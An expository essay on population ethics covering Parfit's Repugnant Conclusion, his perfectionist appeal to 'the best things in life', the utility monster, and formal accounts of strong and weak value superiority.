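# The best things in life: lexically superior goods and the perfectionist utility monster

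## The Repugnant Conclusion, perfectionism and the utility monster

One good is *lexically superior* to another when enough of the first is better than any amount of the second, even though each further unit of the second keeps its full value. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), the philosopher Derek Parfit explored the idea that what he called the best things in life are superior in this way. These are the best creative work, the best experiences of art, the best relationships, and whatever else does most to make life worth living. He hoped the idea might explain why an enormous population with drab lives would not be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The same reasoning might apply to the *perfectionist utility monster*, a hypothetical being so excellent that its good would outrank everyone else's.

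Both ideas belong to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. "Better" and "worse" here describe outcomes rather than conduct, so an outcome is worse if more people suffer or die young in it, whether or not anyone has acted wrongly.

### Welfare and lives barely worth living

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in (pleasure, satisfied desires, or a longer list of goods), but most of the arguments below do not depend on the answer. Venkatesh (2020), in *Repugnance and Perfection*, does not define welfare precisely, and says only that it is positive when a life has the features that make lives good for the people living them to a greater degree than those that make lives bad. On a numerical scale, zero is the level at which a life stops being worth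 living.

A life is barely worth living if its welfare is just above zero. Parfit mentioned lives whose ecstasies only just make up for their agonies, and lives that are painless but dull. His main example uses the dull kind, in which people never suffer but have only "muzak and potatoes", muzak being the background music played in lifts and supermarkets.

Thirty years later, in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) thought this description too simple. He pointed out that people like us would not live such lives even if they lost most external goods. Some would compose long poems in their heads or think about intellectual problems, as some political prisoners have done in solitary confinement, and their lives might be fairly good. Others would find the same conditions worse than nothing. So he asked readers to imagine beings with a much simpler psychology than ours, who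 could have a constant, slight surplus of good over bad.

The correction matters because much of this debate depends on how people react to the example. Venkatesh observes that a drab life has no moments in which pain or sadness dominates, which makes it better in that one respect than any life anyone has yet lived. A reader who imagines a bored human being is imagining something worse than the example specifies, and that mistake may explain some of the reader's distaste. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because a life with nothing to regret and almost nothing to value still seems a poor substitute for a very good one.

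### How the Total View leads to the Repugnant Conclusion

According to the Total View, one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of welfare. If everyone in a population is equally well off, the sum is the number of people multiplied by each person's welfare.

Suppose ten billion people live at level 100 in world A, for a total of one trillion units, and two trillion people live at level 1 in world Z, for a total of two trillion. On the Total View, Z is better than A. At these welfare levels, Z is better whenever it has more than a trillion people. More generally, however good the lives in A are, and however slight the surplus in each life in Z, Z is better on this view if it has enough people. Parfit compared Z to a vast heap of milk bottles that each hold a single drop but together might hold more milk than a few full bottles.

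The Repugnant Conclusion, as Parfit named it, is that however good the lives of, say, ten billion people may be, a large enough population would be better, other things being equal, even if everyone in it had a life barely worth living. The phrase "other things being equal" sets aside complications such as injustice. The numbers are only a convenience, since Parfit did not believe that the quality of people's lives could really differ by precise amounts. His argument assumes only that some people can be worse off than others, by more or by less, in ways that matter morally.

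Most people who encounter the conclusion want to reject it, and some try to dismiss it quickly by saying that Z could never exist because the world lacks the resources to support it. Parfit replied that a principle is wrong if it ranks a terrible outcome as the best one, whether or not anyone can bring that outcome about. For example, if only the relief and prevention of suffering mattered, it would be best if all life on Earth were painlessly destroyed. Pointing out that nobody is able to do this would not defend the view.

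A second suggestion is that the conclusion seems repugnant only because people handle large numbers badly. Parfit agreed that they do, for instance when they underestimate what natural selection can achieve over millions of years, but he denied that this explains the reaction to Z. Those who reject the conclusion believe that *no* number of barely good lives would be better than A, and one can understand and hold that belief without picturing any particular number.

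The obvious replacement for the Total View is the Average Principle, on which an outcome is better when people's lives go better on average. This principle puts A above Z, but it also has implications that few philosophers will accept, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains. For example, it implies that a single life of constant torture at, say, −100 would be worse than a million lives of torture at −99, because the million lives have a slightly higher average.

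The deeper problem is that one can reach the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming the Total View. Venkatesh sets out the shortest route, which Parfit called the Up Down Argument. It starts with A, a world of ten billion people at level 100. The first change raises all of them to 101 and adds a trillion people at level 1, whose lives are worth living and whose presence harms nobody. This looks like an improvement, since the original people are better off and the added lives are good ones for the people living them. The second change puts everyone at level 2. This also looks like an improvement, because it raises the average from just under 2, raises the total from 2.01 to 2.02 trillion, and removes all inequality. If both changes make the outcome better, and "better than" is transitive, then the final world, with about a trillion people at level 2, is better than A.

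Anyone who rejects this argument has to say which step is wrong, and each step is hard to fault. So Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, describe the conclusion as a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal, not just for the Total View.

### Two senses of perfectionism

Parfit also considered what the lives contain, which the numbers leave out. He supposed that at some point between A and Z, the great music disappears, along with most of what people value in art, friendship and work. He suggested that this loss counts against Z and that no increase in the number of people can make up for it. He called this view perfectionism, though the word has a longer history and a wider use.

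In its broad sense, perfectionism is the view that excellence is good in itself. Excellence here means goods such as deep knowledge, great art, achievement and love, valued for their quality and not only for the pleasure they bring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, all perfectionists hold that some activities and states of affairs are good whether or not people desire or enjoy them. In *Perfectionism*, Hurka (2021) lists the traditional perfectionist goods as knowledge, moral virtue, aesthetic appreciation and the achievement of difficult goals, and counts Plato, Aristotle, Marx and Nietzsche among the view's adherents.

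An excellent life in this sense is not necessarily the life that goes best for the person living it. A mathematician who ruins her health to finish a proof may achieve something magnificent but be worse off for it. Excellence and welfare often go together, but an argument about one may not apply to the other.

Parfit uses "perfectionism" in a narrower sense, for a claim about the ranking of outcomes. On his version, a change that takes away one of the best things in life makes the outcome worse, even if it brings a great net benefit to the people it affects. Parfit thought this claim had some plausibility, but admitted that it sometimes seemed crazy to him.

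Perfectionism in the broad sense, which people often confuse with the narrower kind, does not by itself block the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone can believe that knowledge and friendship are good in themselves and still add their value to that of other goods. One version of the Total View does this by summing whatever makes life worth living, not just happiness. Giving excellence more weight does not help either. If an hour of Mozart counts as much as a million hours of muzak, Z has to be much larger, but a large enough Z is still better than A. For A to be better however large Z becomes, the best things must have a priority over the lesser ones that no finite multiplier can express.

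The narrow claim also does not obviously depend on the broad one. John Stuart Mill thought that only pleasure was good in itself, but he ranked some pleasures above others in quality. A follower of Mill could therefore agree with Parfit that losing the best pleasures would make the world worse, whatever people gained in exchange.

(There is a further trap in the terminology. Hurka also distinguishes a broad from a narrow sense, but his narrow perfectionism is the theory that certain goods are good because they develop human nature. Parfit's claim does not rest on any account of human nature.)

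Perfectionism in either sense is about the quality of what lives contain, so it also differs from the view that the best-off people matter most. Parfit noted that the best things in one person's life might be of higher quality than the best things in another's, yet the first life might go worse for the person living it simply because it was much shorter.

### Nozick's monster and Parfit's

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains enormously more happiness from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. He objected that if all that matters is the greatest total happiness, everyone ought to be sacrificed to the monster.

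Parfit did not think this was a good objection to the Total View. He argued that the monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's for its happiness to outweigh the misery of all mankind. Because nobody can imagine such a life even dimly, he thought the case was a poor test of a moral principle.

The monster may not need as much welfare as that reply assumes. It gets resources because each further portion benefits it more than it would benefit anyone else. Suppose that one more meal always adds two units to the monster's welfare and never more than one unit to anybody else's. Total welfare is then greatest when the monster gets every meal, even if it begins in misery and ends up no happier than a contented human being. Still, Parfit was surely right that a being whose welfare far exceeds that of all humanity is very hard to imagine.

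Parfit also pointed out that world Z is another utility monster. Its greater sum of happiness comes from a vast increase in the number of lives, rather than in the quality of one life as in Nozick's case. Unlike Nozick's monster, Z is easy to imagine, because we need only picture one life of muzak and potatoes and then very many more like it.

Perfectionism in Parfit's sense is a defence against a utility monster made up of a vast number of people. If no quantity of muzak and potatoes makes up for the loss of the best things in life, then Z cannot become better than A by growing. But this defence lets a difference in quality outweigh any difference in quantity, and it is not clear why the scale of quality should end with human beings. A superintelligence, meaning a possible mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, might know, create or understand things that stand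 to Mozart's music roughly as Mozart's music stands to muzak. It would then be a utility monster because of the excellence of what it did, and unlike Nozick's monster it would need no more happiness than anyone else. If the best things in life outweigh any number of drab lives, the still greater excellences of a superior mind may outweigh everything in ours.

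## Parfit's appeal to the best things in life

Parfit introduces the best things in life only near the end of *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*. By then he has built an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion that he cannot answer while describing people solely by how well off they are. He replies by first making a claim about what would be best for a single person, and then asking whether a similar claim holds for whole worlds. His reply depends heavily on how similar the two claims are.

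### The Century of Ecstasy and the Drab Eternity

Suppose someone can choose between two futures. In the Century of Ecstasy, she lives for another hundred years of extremely high quality. In the Drab Eternity, she lives forever and nothing bad happens to her, but the only good things she has are muzak and potatoes. Parfit believed the Century of Ecstasy would give him the better future, and he would have chosen it. He expected many people to agree.

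Adding up the value of each day gives the opposite ranking. If a day of ecstasy is worth a thousand units to her and a drab day is worth one, the Century is worth about 36.5 million units. The Drab Eternity reaches that total after 100,000 years and then keeps growing. Different numbers would change only how long this takes. As long as the Century has a finite value *V* and every drab day adds the same small value *v*, the eternity's total exceeds the Century's after *V*/*v* days.

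Parfit rejected the assumption that the value of both futures lies on one scale. He compared his view to Mill's claim that human pleasures differ in quality from those of a pig. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that comparing pleasures by quality must come down to comparing them by quantity, so that a "higher" pleasure is just a bigger one. Parfit agreed that this would be true if all pleasures lay on the same scale, but he denied that they do. He thought that each drab day would be worth living, but that no number of them could be as good for him as the Century.

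The evidence for this is mostly the preference itself. Some people may prefer the Century because they picture themselves getting bored, even though the example rules out boredom. Still, the case has one advantage over world Z as a test. It involves only one person, so views about fairness, or about whether it is good to create extra people, can't explain the reaction.

### Newman, Socrates and the Lexical View

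Cardinal Newman had already made a theological claim of this kind about whole outcomes. He counted both pain and sin as evils, but thought the smallest sin worse than any amount of pain. He concluded that it would be less bad for all mankind to suffer the most extreme agony than for one person to commit a single venial (minor) sin.

Parfit (1984) had already tried to adapt this idea to populations in *Reasons and Persons*. Oysters, if they are conscious, and pigs outside factory farms may have lives worth living, but he found it plausible that no amount of the value in such lives could be as good as the value in the life of Socrates. To block the Repugnant Conclusion, though, he needed to make the same sort of claim about human lives. So he marked two levels on the scale of quality of life, and called lives below the lower level Mediocre and lives above the higher level Blissful. On what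 he called the Lexical View, an extra life worth living always makes the outcome better, but no amount of Mediocre lives could have as much value as one Blissful life.

The Lexical View gives priority to lives at a high level. Two years later, Parfit instead gave priority to certain things that lives contain, perhaps because of the argument he was trying to answer.

### The series from A+ to Omega 100

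That argument resembles the Up Down Argument, except that the best lives get worse in many small steps instead of one large one. It starts from a world called A+, which might contain ten billion people in two equal-sized groups. Even the worse-off group has an extremely high quality of life.

Parfit set the story in the distant future. In A+, humans have colonised one other planet, near a distant star. In Alpha, another possible outcome, they have colonised thousands. In Parfit's diagram of the series, both groups from A+ are at level 105 in Alpha, higher than either is in A+, and very many other groups are at level 45. The planets are too far apart for the people on one to help the people on another, so the inequality is nobody's fault.

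Parfit thought it very hard to deny that Alpha is better than A+. Everyone who exists in A+ would be better off in Alpha, and the extra people have lives worth living. He had to assume only that the extra lives do not make the outcome worse, not that adding people is good in itself.

A critic might object to the inequality in Alpha. Parfit replied that the gap between the best-off and worst-off people is slightly wider in Alpha, but that the proportions are much better. Half the people in A+ are better off than the other half, whereas in Alpha almost everyone is equally well off and the better-off people are a fraction of one per cent. Not everyone will find Alpha's pattern less bad. But a critic who finds it worse must also think that this difference in inequality matters more than the fact that everyone in A+ would have been better off in Alpha.

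Another critic might object that the people at level 45 are worse off than anyone in A+. Parfit answered that the worst-off group in a world might have been better off in two ways. Its members might have had better lives, or they might never have existed, in which case another group would be the worst off. He saw no moral merit in the second. If it had any, he argued, it might be best if only the best-off nation, perhaps the Norwegians, had children from now on.

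The next steps level the population. From Alpha to Beta, the best-off people fall from 105 to 104, and an equally large group at 45 gains far more. If that group also rises to 104, each of its members gains 59 units for every unit that a person at the top loses. In Gamma the best-off people are at 103, and similar steps lead down to Omega. The pattern then repeats at lower levels. Everyone in Omega would be better off in Alpha 2, where the best-off people are at 95 and very many additional groups are at 40, and more levelling leads to Omega 2. The series ends with Omega 100, a vast population whose lives are all barely worth living. If every step makes the outcome better, Omega 100 is better than A+.

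Parfit's series differs from the similar-looking puzzle of the heap, in which someone removes grains of sand one at a time and still seems to have a heap at the end. Parfit pointed out that the puzzle depends on steps that supposedly make no difference. Every step in his series is supposed to make things *better*, so solving that puzzle would not help here.

### Losing Mozart, and losing a bad Bolero

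Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to reject at least one step. The step from A+ to Alpha is hard to reject, as are the later steps like it. Parfit let his readers suppose that people are better off in Alpha because the best things in their lives are even better there, which gives anyone who cares about those things an extra reason to welcome the step. That leaves only the levelling steps to reject.

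One could refuse a levelling step on the ground that the best-off people matter most. This is elitism, the reverse of the philosopher John Rawls's view that the worst-off matter most. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit had used an earlier version of the series and concluded that elitism was the only way to refuse. He then applied elitism to the actual world by supposing that some Europeans have lives just above the Blissful Level. On an elitist version of the Lexical View, even a far greater gain to malnourished African children would not make up for a loss that took these Europeans below that level. Parfit found this hard to believe, but he also found it hard to believe that the last world in the series was better than the first, and he left the problem unsolved.

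In 1986 he gave another reason for refusal by specifying what the best-off people lose. He supposed that Mozart's music disappears in the move from Alpha to Beta and Haydn's in the move to Gamma, and that the next two moves destroy Venice and then Verona. A perfectionist can then object to Beta because the world has lost Mozart's music, and this objection doesn't depend on the people who had that music being the best off.

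Parfit explained in a note why losing Mozart lowers the welfare of the people at the top by only one unit. They lose a few performances of Mozart but get many extra performances of Haydn, which for them nearly outweigh the loss.

Near the other end of the series, the same objection would be silly. Suppose that the best thing left in one world is a bad performance of Ravel's *Bolero*, and the best thing left in the next is an even worse performance. Parfit thought that nobody could seriously object to this loss if the change greatly benefited the worst-off. So "the best things in life" must be things that meet some absolute standard, as Mozart's music does and the bad *Bolero* does not, rather than the best things a particular world has left. Any perfectionist objection therefore has to come early in the series.

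Rejecting one early step is not enough, however. Someone who rejects the step to Beta but accepts every later step as an improvement must conclude that Omega 100 is better than Beta, where billions of people live at level 104 with Haydn, Venice and almost everything else except Mozart. That is hardly less repugnant than the original conclusion. The perfectionist must therefore reject a whole run of steps near the top and explain why the rejections stop somewhere between the loss of Verona and the loss of the *Bolero*.

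The philosopher James Griffin made a similar proposal the same year in his book *Well-Being*, but he put the stopping point much lower. In the passage that Venkatesh quotes, Griffin suggests that we might stop the slide where people lose the capacity to appreciate beauty, to form deep loving relationships, and to accomplish anything beyond staying alive. It is easier to believe that no increase in numbers makes up for losing all of that than for losing one composer. But Griffin's stopping point protects much less, because it allows the loss of Mozart and Venice as long as the people who remain can still love one another and find something beautiful.

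### How perfectionism differs from elitism

Elitists and perfectionists both object to the move from Alpha to Beta, and following either view would deny the same people at level 45 a large gain. They disagree in other cases. Suppose the best-off people fall to 104 because their houses get smaller, while Mozart's music survives. The elitist still objects, but the perfectionist does not. Now suppose that only some people at level 45 still play Mozart, and that a change makes them much better off but ends their playing. Only the perfectionist objects to this change.

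Parfit called elitism morally monstrous but thought that perfectionism, whatever else was wrong with it, was not. The two views do differ in their reasons, since perfectionists, unlike elitists, do not think that anyone's welfare matters less because she is badly off. But this might not comfort a person at level 45 much, since she would forgo perhaps 59 units of welfare for music that she may never hear.

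### Worlds where the best things survive, thinly spread

Parfit also removed the loss of the best things from his examples to test how much of the repugnance depended on it. He began with a mild case, in which world B has twice as many people as world A and they are all worse off. He then supposed that the best things in life are better in B, and that people there are worse off only because they have many fewer of them. They hear good music a few times in their lives, whereas people in A often hear music that is nearly as good. If that were the difference, Parfit wrote, he would stop believing that B was worse.

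Suppose that everyone in World Z has one of the best experiences, or takes part in one of the best activities, exactly once, and that the rest of their lives is muzak and potatoes. Parfit still found it hard to believe that this world would be better than one with ten billion people whose lives are very well worth living, though he found the belief less repugnant than before.

On Parfit's account, the usual version of Z puts people off because its lives are barely worth living and because most of the good things in life are gone. Perfectionism addresses only the second problem. Even if each life in Z has few of the best things, Z can contain more of them in total than A. If ten billion people in A have a hundred of the best experiences each, that makes a trillion. Two trillion people in Z with one each have twice as many. A perfectionist who simply counted such experiences would have to prefer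 Z, so Parfit's remaining reluctance presumably comes from how little each life in Z is worth to the person living it.

### Good for people, or good impersonally

Parfit's appeal to the best things in life is ambiguous about what makes them so valuable. They might be the things that are best *for* the people who have them, or they might also have what philosophers call impersonal value, which means they make the world better beyond their benefit to anyone.

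The Century of Ecstasy concerns what is good for someone, since Parfit claimed that it would give *him* a better life. But the series depends on impersonal value. The perfectionist claims that losing one of the best things makes an outcome worse even if the people affected get a great net benefit. If Mozart's music were better for its listeners than any amount of lesser goods, losing it would harm them immensely. The people affected would then not gain on balance, so the perfectionist's claim would have no cases to apply to.

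When the listeners' welfare falls from 105 to 104, this one-unit loss already includes everything Mozart's music did for them, minus whatever they gain from the extra Haydn. A perfectionist who thinks the loss counts for more than one unit per listener must be counting something other than their welfare.

Parfit's wording supports the impersonal reading. He introduced the claim as being about the goodness of outcomes and expressly not about the value of different futures for one person. He also wrote that people who worry about overpopulation are only partly concerned with what each life is worth to the person living it, and that they also care whether certain kinds of experience and activity disappear from the world. This leaves open whether the loss of a single instance matters or only the loss of the whole kind. When Parfit listed the best things again in his 2016 paper, he included the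 existence of morally good people, which fits this reading well because being good can require great personal sacrifice.

Parfit had already drawn this distinction in *Reasons and Persons*, in defence of a different theory. There he separated a life's personal value, which is its value to the person who lives it, from the value it contributes to the outcome. Venkatesh relies on the same distinction when he argues that two lives with equal welfare can add unequally to the goodness of a population.

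Impersonal value in this sense still depends on people, because the best things in life exist only in lives. A Mozart score on a dead planet is not one of them, since nobody there is composing, playing or listening. But on this view, the best things add more value to the world than they do to the lives of the people who have them. This is how the perfectionist utility monster could matter so much without being any happier than the rest of us.

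If this reading is right, the Century of Ecstasy supports perfectionism less than it seems to. Parfit argued by analogy from one life to whole worlds, but the two cases differ in who bears the loss. Someone who chooses the Century gives up her own drab years and gets the ecstasy in return. If we keep Mozart's music rather than greatly benefit the worst-off, the people who lose out are not the ones who hear the music. So one can accept Parfit's claim about single lives and doubt his claim about worlds. Conversely, one can think that a long enough drab life would be better for oneself, but that losing Mozart's music would make the world worse whatever it gained in exchange.

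Other philosophers will deny that this kind of impersonal value exists. To them, a change that benefits people on balance and makes the distribution more equal is simply an improvement, and the disappearance of Mozart matters only to the extent that it makes somebody's life go worse. Parfit appealed to a concern he thought most people share, rather than trying to refute these philosophers.

### Parfit's own doubts

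Parfit himself raised two objections to perfectionism. The first concerns great suffering: he rejected what he called the Nietzschean view, that preventing such suffering ranks wholly below preserving or creating the best things in life. He did not say what perfectionists should hold instead, because nobody in his series suffers greatly. The second is that Mozart and muzak, unlike sin and pain, lie at the ends of a fairly smooth range, which makes it hard to defend the view that the best is worth more than any amount of what is nearly as good.

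After listing these problems, Parfit admitted that the view sometimes seemed crazy to him. His closing defence was that perfectionism is at least not monstrous, as elitism is, and that he could not see how else to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. This argument by elimination works only for people who agree that the alternatives fail. It has no force against philosophers who are willing to accept the Repugnant Conclusion or who deny that Alpha is better than A+. For them, the only support Parfit offers is the example of Mozart.

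## What it means for one good to be superior to another

Parfit claimed that no number of drab days could be as good for him as a century of ecstasy. He left open how much ecstasy this takes. A single day of it might be better than any number of drab days, or perhaps only a long stretch is. The difference matters for the perfectionist utility monster because the monster is a single being. Its claim is much stronger if one excellent life outranks any number of lesser ones than if only billions of excellent lives do.

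### Strong and weak superiority

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, consider two types of goods, A and B, where more of either is better than less. They define three relations roughly as follows:

- A is *strongly superior* to B if any amount of A is better than any amount of B.
- A is *weakly superior* to B if some sufficient amount of A is better than any amount of B.
- B has the *Archimedean property* relative to A if, for any amount of A, some amount of B is at least as good.

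The Archimedean property takes its name from a fact about numbers. If you add any positive number to itself enough times, the total will be at least as large as any other number you choose. Most everyday goods seem to work like this. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz imagine someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen. She will probably change her mind at some point as the Copenhagen holiday gets longer. People who believe in strong or weak superiority think that for certain goods no such point exists.

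Strong superiority entails weak superiority, but not the other way round. Suppose a hundred evenings of Mozart are better than any amount of muzak, but one evening is not better than ten thousand hours of muzak. Then Mozart is weakly but not strongly superior to muzak.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz make "amount" exact by counting objects, which might be experiences, years or whole lives. They assume that any finite number of objects can form a larger whole, and that adding another object of the same type always makes such a whole better. They also assume that "at least as good as" is transitive and *complete*, which means that of any two things, at least one is at least as good as the other. An object *e* is strongly superior to an object *f* if one *e* is better than any number of *f*-objects. It is weakly superior if there is some number *m* such that *m* *e*-objects are better than any number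 of *f*-objects.

The second definition requires a single *m* that is enough against every *n*. If one could choose *m* after learning *n*, almost any good would be weakly superior to almost any other, since a large enough amount of one good is usually better than any given amount of another.

Whether a superiority is strong or weak also depends partly on what counts as one unit of the superior good. If a hundred evenings of Mozart are better than any amount of muzak, then a season of a hundred evenings, counted as one unit, is strongly superior to an hour of muzak.

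Griffin had already drawn the distinction in *Well-Being*, where he called strong superiority "trumping" and weak superiority "discontinuity". He found discontinuity more plausible, and thought that fifty years at a very high level might outrank any number of years in which a person has just enough simple pleasure to outweigh the pain. One can agree and still deny that a single afternoon at that level would outrank them.

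### From Hutcheson to Griffin

Philosophers asserted both relations long before Griffin named them. Francis Hutcheson, in a treatise finished in 1738 and published after his death, wrote that exercising virtue for a short period has incomparably greater value than the most lasting sensual pleasure. This is close to strong superiority, which would require the same to be true of any period of virtue, however short. Newman's claim about sin and pain is strong superiority applied to evils, since it covers even the smallest sin.

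Mill's claim about higher pleasures also looks like strong superiority. He said that people who know both kinds of pleasure would not give up the higher kind for any quantity of the lower kind "which their nature is capable of". But taken literally, this covers only as much lower pleasure as a human being could enjoy, and a Drab Eternity contains far more.

Franz Brentano, writing in 1907, thought it quite possible that some goods could increase indefinitely without ever exceeding a given finite good. If he meant a finite *amount* of some other good, this is weak superiority. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that he may instead have meant a good whose *value* is finite, in which case he was also claiming that a superior good need not be infinitely valuable. (Brentano credited the strong version to Pascal, and Hastings Rashdall gave the idea a racist form in the same year.)

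In 1930, W. D. Ross thought it likely that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue, which is again strong superiority. He said that virtue begins at a point on the scale of value higher than pleasure ever reaches, which suggests a single scale on which the value of pleasure has an upper limit. But he also said that virtue belongs to a higher *order* of value, which suggests that no common scale can measure both.

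Hutcheson and Ross were comparing features of lives rather than separate objects, and whether one feature is superior to another can depend on the starting point. John Broome and Rabinowicz discuss this in an appendix to an earlier paper, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's *Millian Superiorities*. They define one feature as superior to another, relative to a starting point, if any improvement in the first is better than any change in the second. In their example, any improvement in nourishment may be better for a starving person than any amount of entertainment, but the reverse may be true for someone with plenty to eat. Anyone who thinks great art is superior in this sense should therefore specify whether it is superior from every starting point, including one where people are hungry.

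### Three models of superiority

The simplest model gives each unit of the greater good infinite value. Strong superiority follows because no finite number of finitely valuable things can match an infinitely valuable one. But the model goes wrong when we compare different amounts of the greater good. If one excellent life has infinite value, a second adds nothing to the total, because infinity plus infinity is no larger than infinity. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz observe that it is then hard to understand how two such lives could be better than one.

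Ordered pairs avoid this problem. In *Totalism without Repugnance*, Nebel (2022) represents the value of a life with two numbers, (*i*, *t*). The first measures important goods, which might include virtue, knowledge and friendship. The second measures trivial goods, such as mild sensory pleasures. The life with the higher *i* is better, and *t* matters only if the two lives tie on *i*. Philosophers call such an ordering lexical because dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.

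The value of a world is the sum of the values of its lives, with each component added separately. Suppose that every life in world A is (2, 5) and every life in world Z is (0, 1). Ten billion lives in A come to (20 billion, 50 billion). A trillion lives in Z come to (0, 1 trillion), and adding more lives increases only the second number. A is therefore better however many people Z contains, because A's first number is 20 billion and Z's is 0. Still, the last life in Z adds as much value as the first, and Z would be worse without it.

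Nebel argues that this is a version of the Total View. The better world is still the one with the greater sum of welfare, but the sum is now a pair of numbers instead of one. The method also works for bad things. In an example from Knutsson (2016), a grave bad is strongly worse than a lesser one, so a scenario with two grave bads and four lesser ones (−2, −4) is worse than a scenario with one grave bad and five lesser ones (−1, −5).

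If important goods can come in tiny amounts, the method leads back to something like the Repugnant Conclusion. A population of 21 trillion people with lives at (0.001, 0), which contain barely any friendship or knowledge, has a total of (21 billion, 0). This exceeds A's 20 billion on the first component. Nebel replies that some important goods may be all-or-nothing, for instance if what matters is whether a life is meaningful enough and not how meaningful it is. Alternatively, a life might score above zero on *i* only if it combines several important goods, and even the poorest life of that kind would be quite good. Nebel still rejects the simple ordering, because he thinks lexical superiority in its standard form is implausibly extreme. Under this ordering, the smallest gain in important goods outweighs any loss of trivial ones.

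In the remaining model, the total value of the lesser good has an upper limit. Each further unit adds some value, but less than the unit before, so the total approaches the limit without reaching it, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one. If a single unit of the greater good is worth at least as much as this limit, it is better than any quantity of the lesser good. The model can represent the value of both goods with finite numbers on a single scale.

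Writers differ on whether to call this last kind of superiority lexical. Knutsson uses "lexicality" and "superiority" as synonyms, but expects Rabinowicz would object. In the narrower sense, the pairs count as lexical but a good with a ceiling does not, because its further units do not keep their full value.

### Strong superiority reached by small steps

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz use the ceiling model for a deliberately artificial example. It has three types of object, here called gold, silver and bronze. A single gold object is worth 5, a single silver object 3 and a single bronze object 2. Each extra object of the same type adds half as much value as the previous one.

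| Number of objects | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 5.25 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 9.375 | 5.625 | 3.75 |
| Limit | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Gold is strongly superior to bronze, because one gold object is worth 5 and any number of bronze objects is worth less than 4. But gold is not strongly superior to silver, since three silver objects are worth 5.25. Silver is not strongly superior to bronze either, since three bronze objects are worth 3.5 and one silver object is worth only 3. So the first good in this series is strongly superior to the last, even though no good in it is strongly superior to the next.

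Some philosophers had thought this impossible. They assumed that a strongly superior object must be infinitely better, and inferred that any series leading down from it to the inferior one must include an infinite drop somewhere. In this example, though, a single gold object is worth only three units more than a bronze one. (Two gold objects are better than any number of silver ones, so gold is *weakly* superior to silver, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that weak superiority has to appear between some neighbours in any series of this kind.)

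The pattern does not depend on the odd numbers. Suppose again that a hundred evenings of Mozart are better than any amount of muzak, but one evening is not. A series can then run from a hundred evenings of Mozart down to one, dropping one evening at a time, and end with an hour of muzak. The hundred evenings are strongly superior to the hour of muzak, yet no item is strongly superior to the next. Three lots of ninety-nine evenings contain more Mozart than one lot of a hundred, the same holds at each step down to a single evening, and enough muzak can match that evening. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that one can build such a series whenever a better object is weakly but not strongly superior to a worse one.

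### What Independence rules out

Strangely, in the gold, silver and bronze example, replacing each part of a collection with something better can make the whole worse. Three silver objects are worth 5.25 together. Three bronze objects by themselves are worth more than one silver object, so replacing each silver object with three bronze ones looks like an improvement. But the result is nine bronze objects, which are worth slightly less than 4 together.

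The principle of Independence rules this out. It holds that one thing is at least as good as another if and only if replacing the second with the first always gives a whole that is at least as good. Independence follows from the view that value is *additive*, meaning that a whole is worth the sum of what its parts are worth, but one can accept Independence without holding that view.

Jensen (2007), in *Superiority in Value and the Repugnant Conclusion*, proved that weak superiority implies strong superiority, given independence. That is, if enough of one good is better than any amount of another, then a single unit of the first is better than any amount of the second.

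The Mozart example illustrates the proof. If one evening of Mozart is not better than ten thousand hours of muzak, then by completeness the ten thousand hours are at least as good as the evening. If we replace two evenings of Mozart, one at a time, with ten thousand hours of muzak each, Independence implies that neither replacement makes the whole worse, so twenty thousand hours are at least as good as two evenings. By the same reasoning, a million hours are at least as good as a hundred evenings. This works for any number of evenings, so no number of evenings is better than every amount of muzak.

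Griffin wanted lesser goods to outweigh small amounts of a greater good but not large amounts. He also held that the lesser goods fall short even though their value stays constant. Jensen's proof is a problem for this view because it shows that, if value is additive, lesser goods that can match a small amount of the greater good can match a large amount too.

Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, points out that the proof needs only half of Independence. That half is the modest principle that replacing something with a thing at least as good never makes the whole worse. Cato concludes that it is harder than it looks to defend weak superiority while rejecting strong superiority.

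One can keep the two relations distinct by giving up even this half of Independence, but weak superiority then means much less than it seemed to. Jensen shows that whether one object is weakly superior to another depends entirely on how a heap's value changes as objects are added, not on how good a single object is. Suppose that a copper object is worth 2, less than a silver one, and that each extra copper object adds nine-tenths as much as the one before. Four copper objects are then worth about 6.9, which is more than any number of silver objects. Copper is therefore weakly superior to silver, even though a single silver object is better. So weak superiority of this kind need not involve a radical difference in value.

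Superiority also does not require infinite value, even for someone who accepts Independence. It does if value is additive on a single scale, because enough units of any fixed size add up to any finite total. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that if there are only countably many levels of goodness, finite numbers can represent the whole ranking. For example, if both kinds of goods in Nebel's pairs come in whole units, we can give the pair (*i*, *t*) the number *i* + *t*/(*t* + 1). A thing with no important goods and nine trivial ones gets 0.9, and with a million trivial ones it gets slightly less than 1. A thing with one important good and no trivial ones gets exactly 1. These numbers put every pair in the right order, and Independence holds, because adding the same goods to two pairs never changes which is better. But the number for a whole is not the sum of the numbers for its parts, so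 the numbers represent only the order of the pairs, not how much better one is than another.

### Within a life and between populations

Superiority can arise at different stages. Moments of pleasure add up to the pleasure in a life, that pleasure, along with other goods, contributes to the person's welfare, and people's welfare contributes to the value of a population. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that superiority at one stage does not imply superiority at another.

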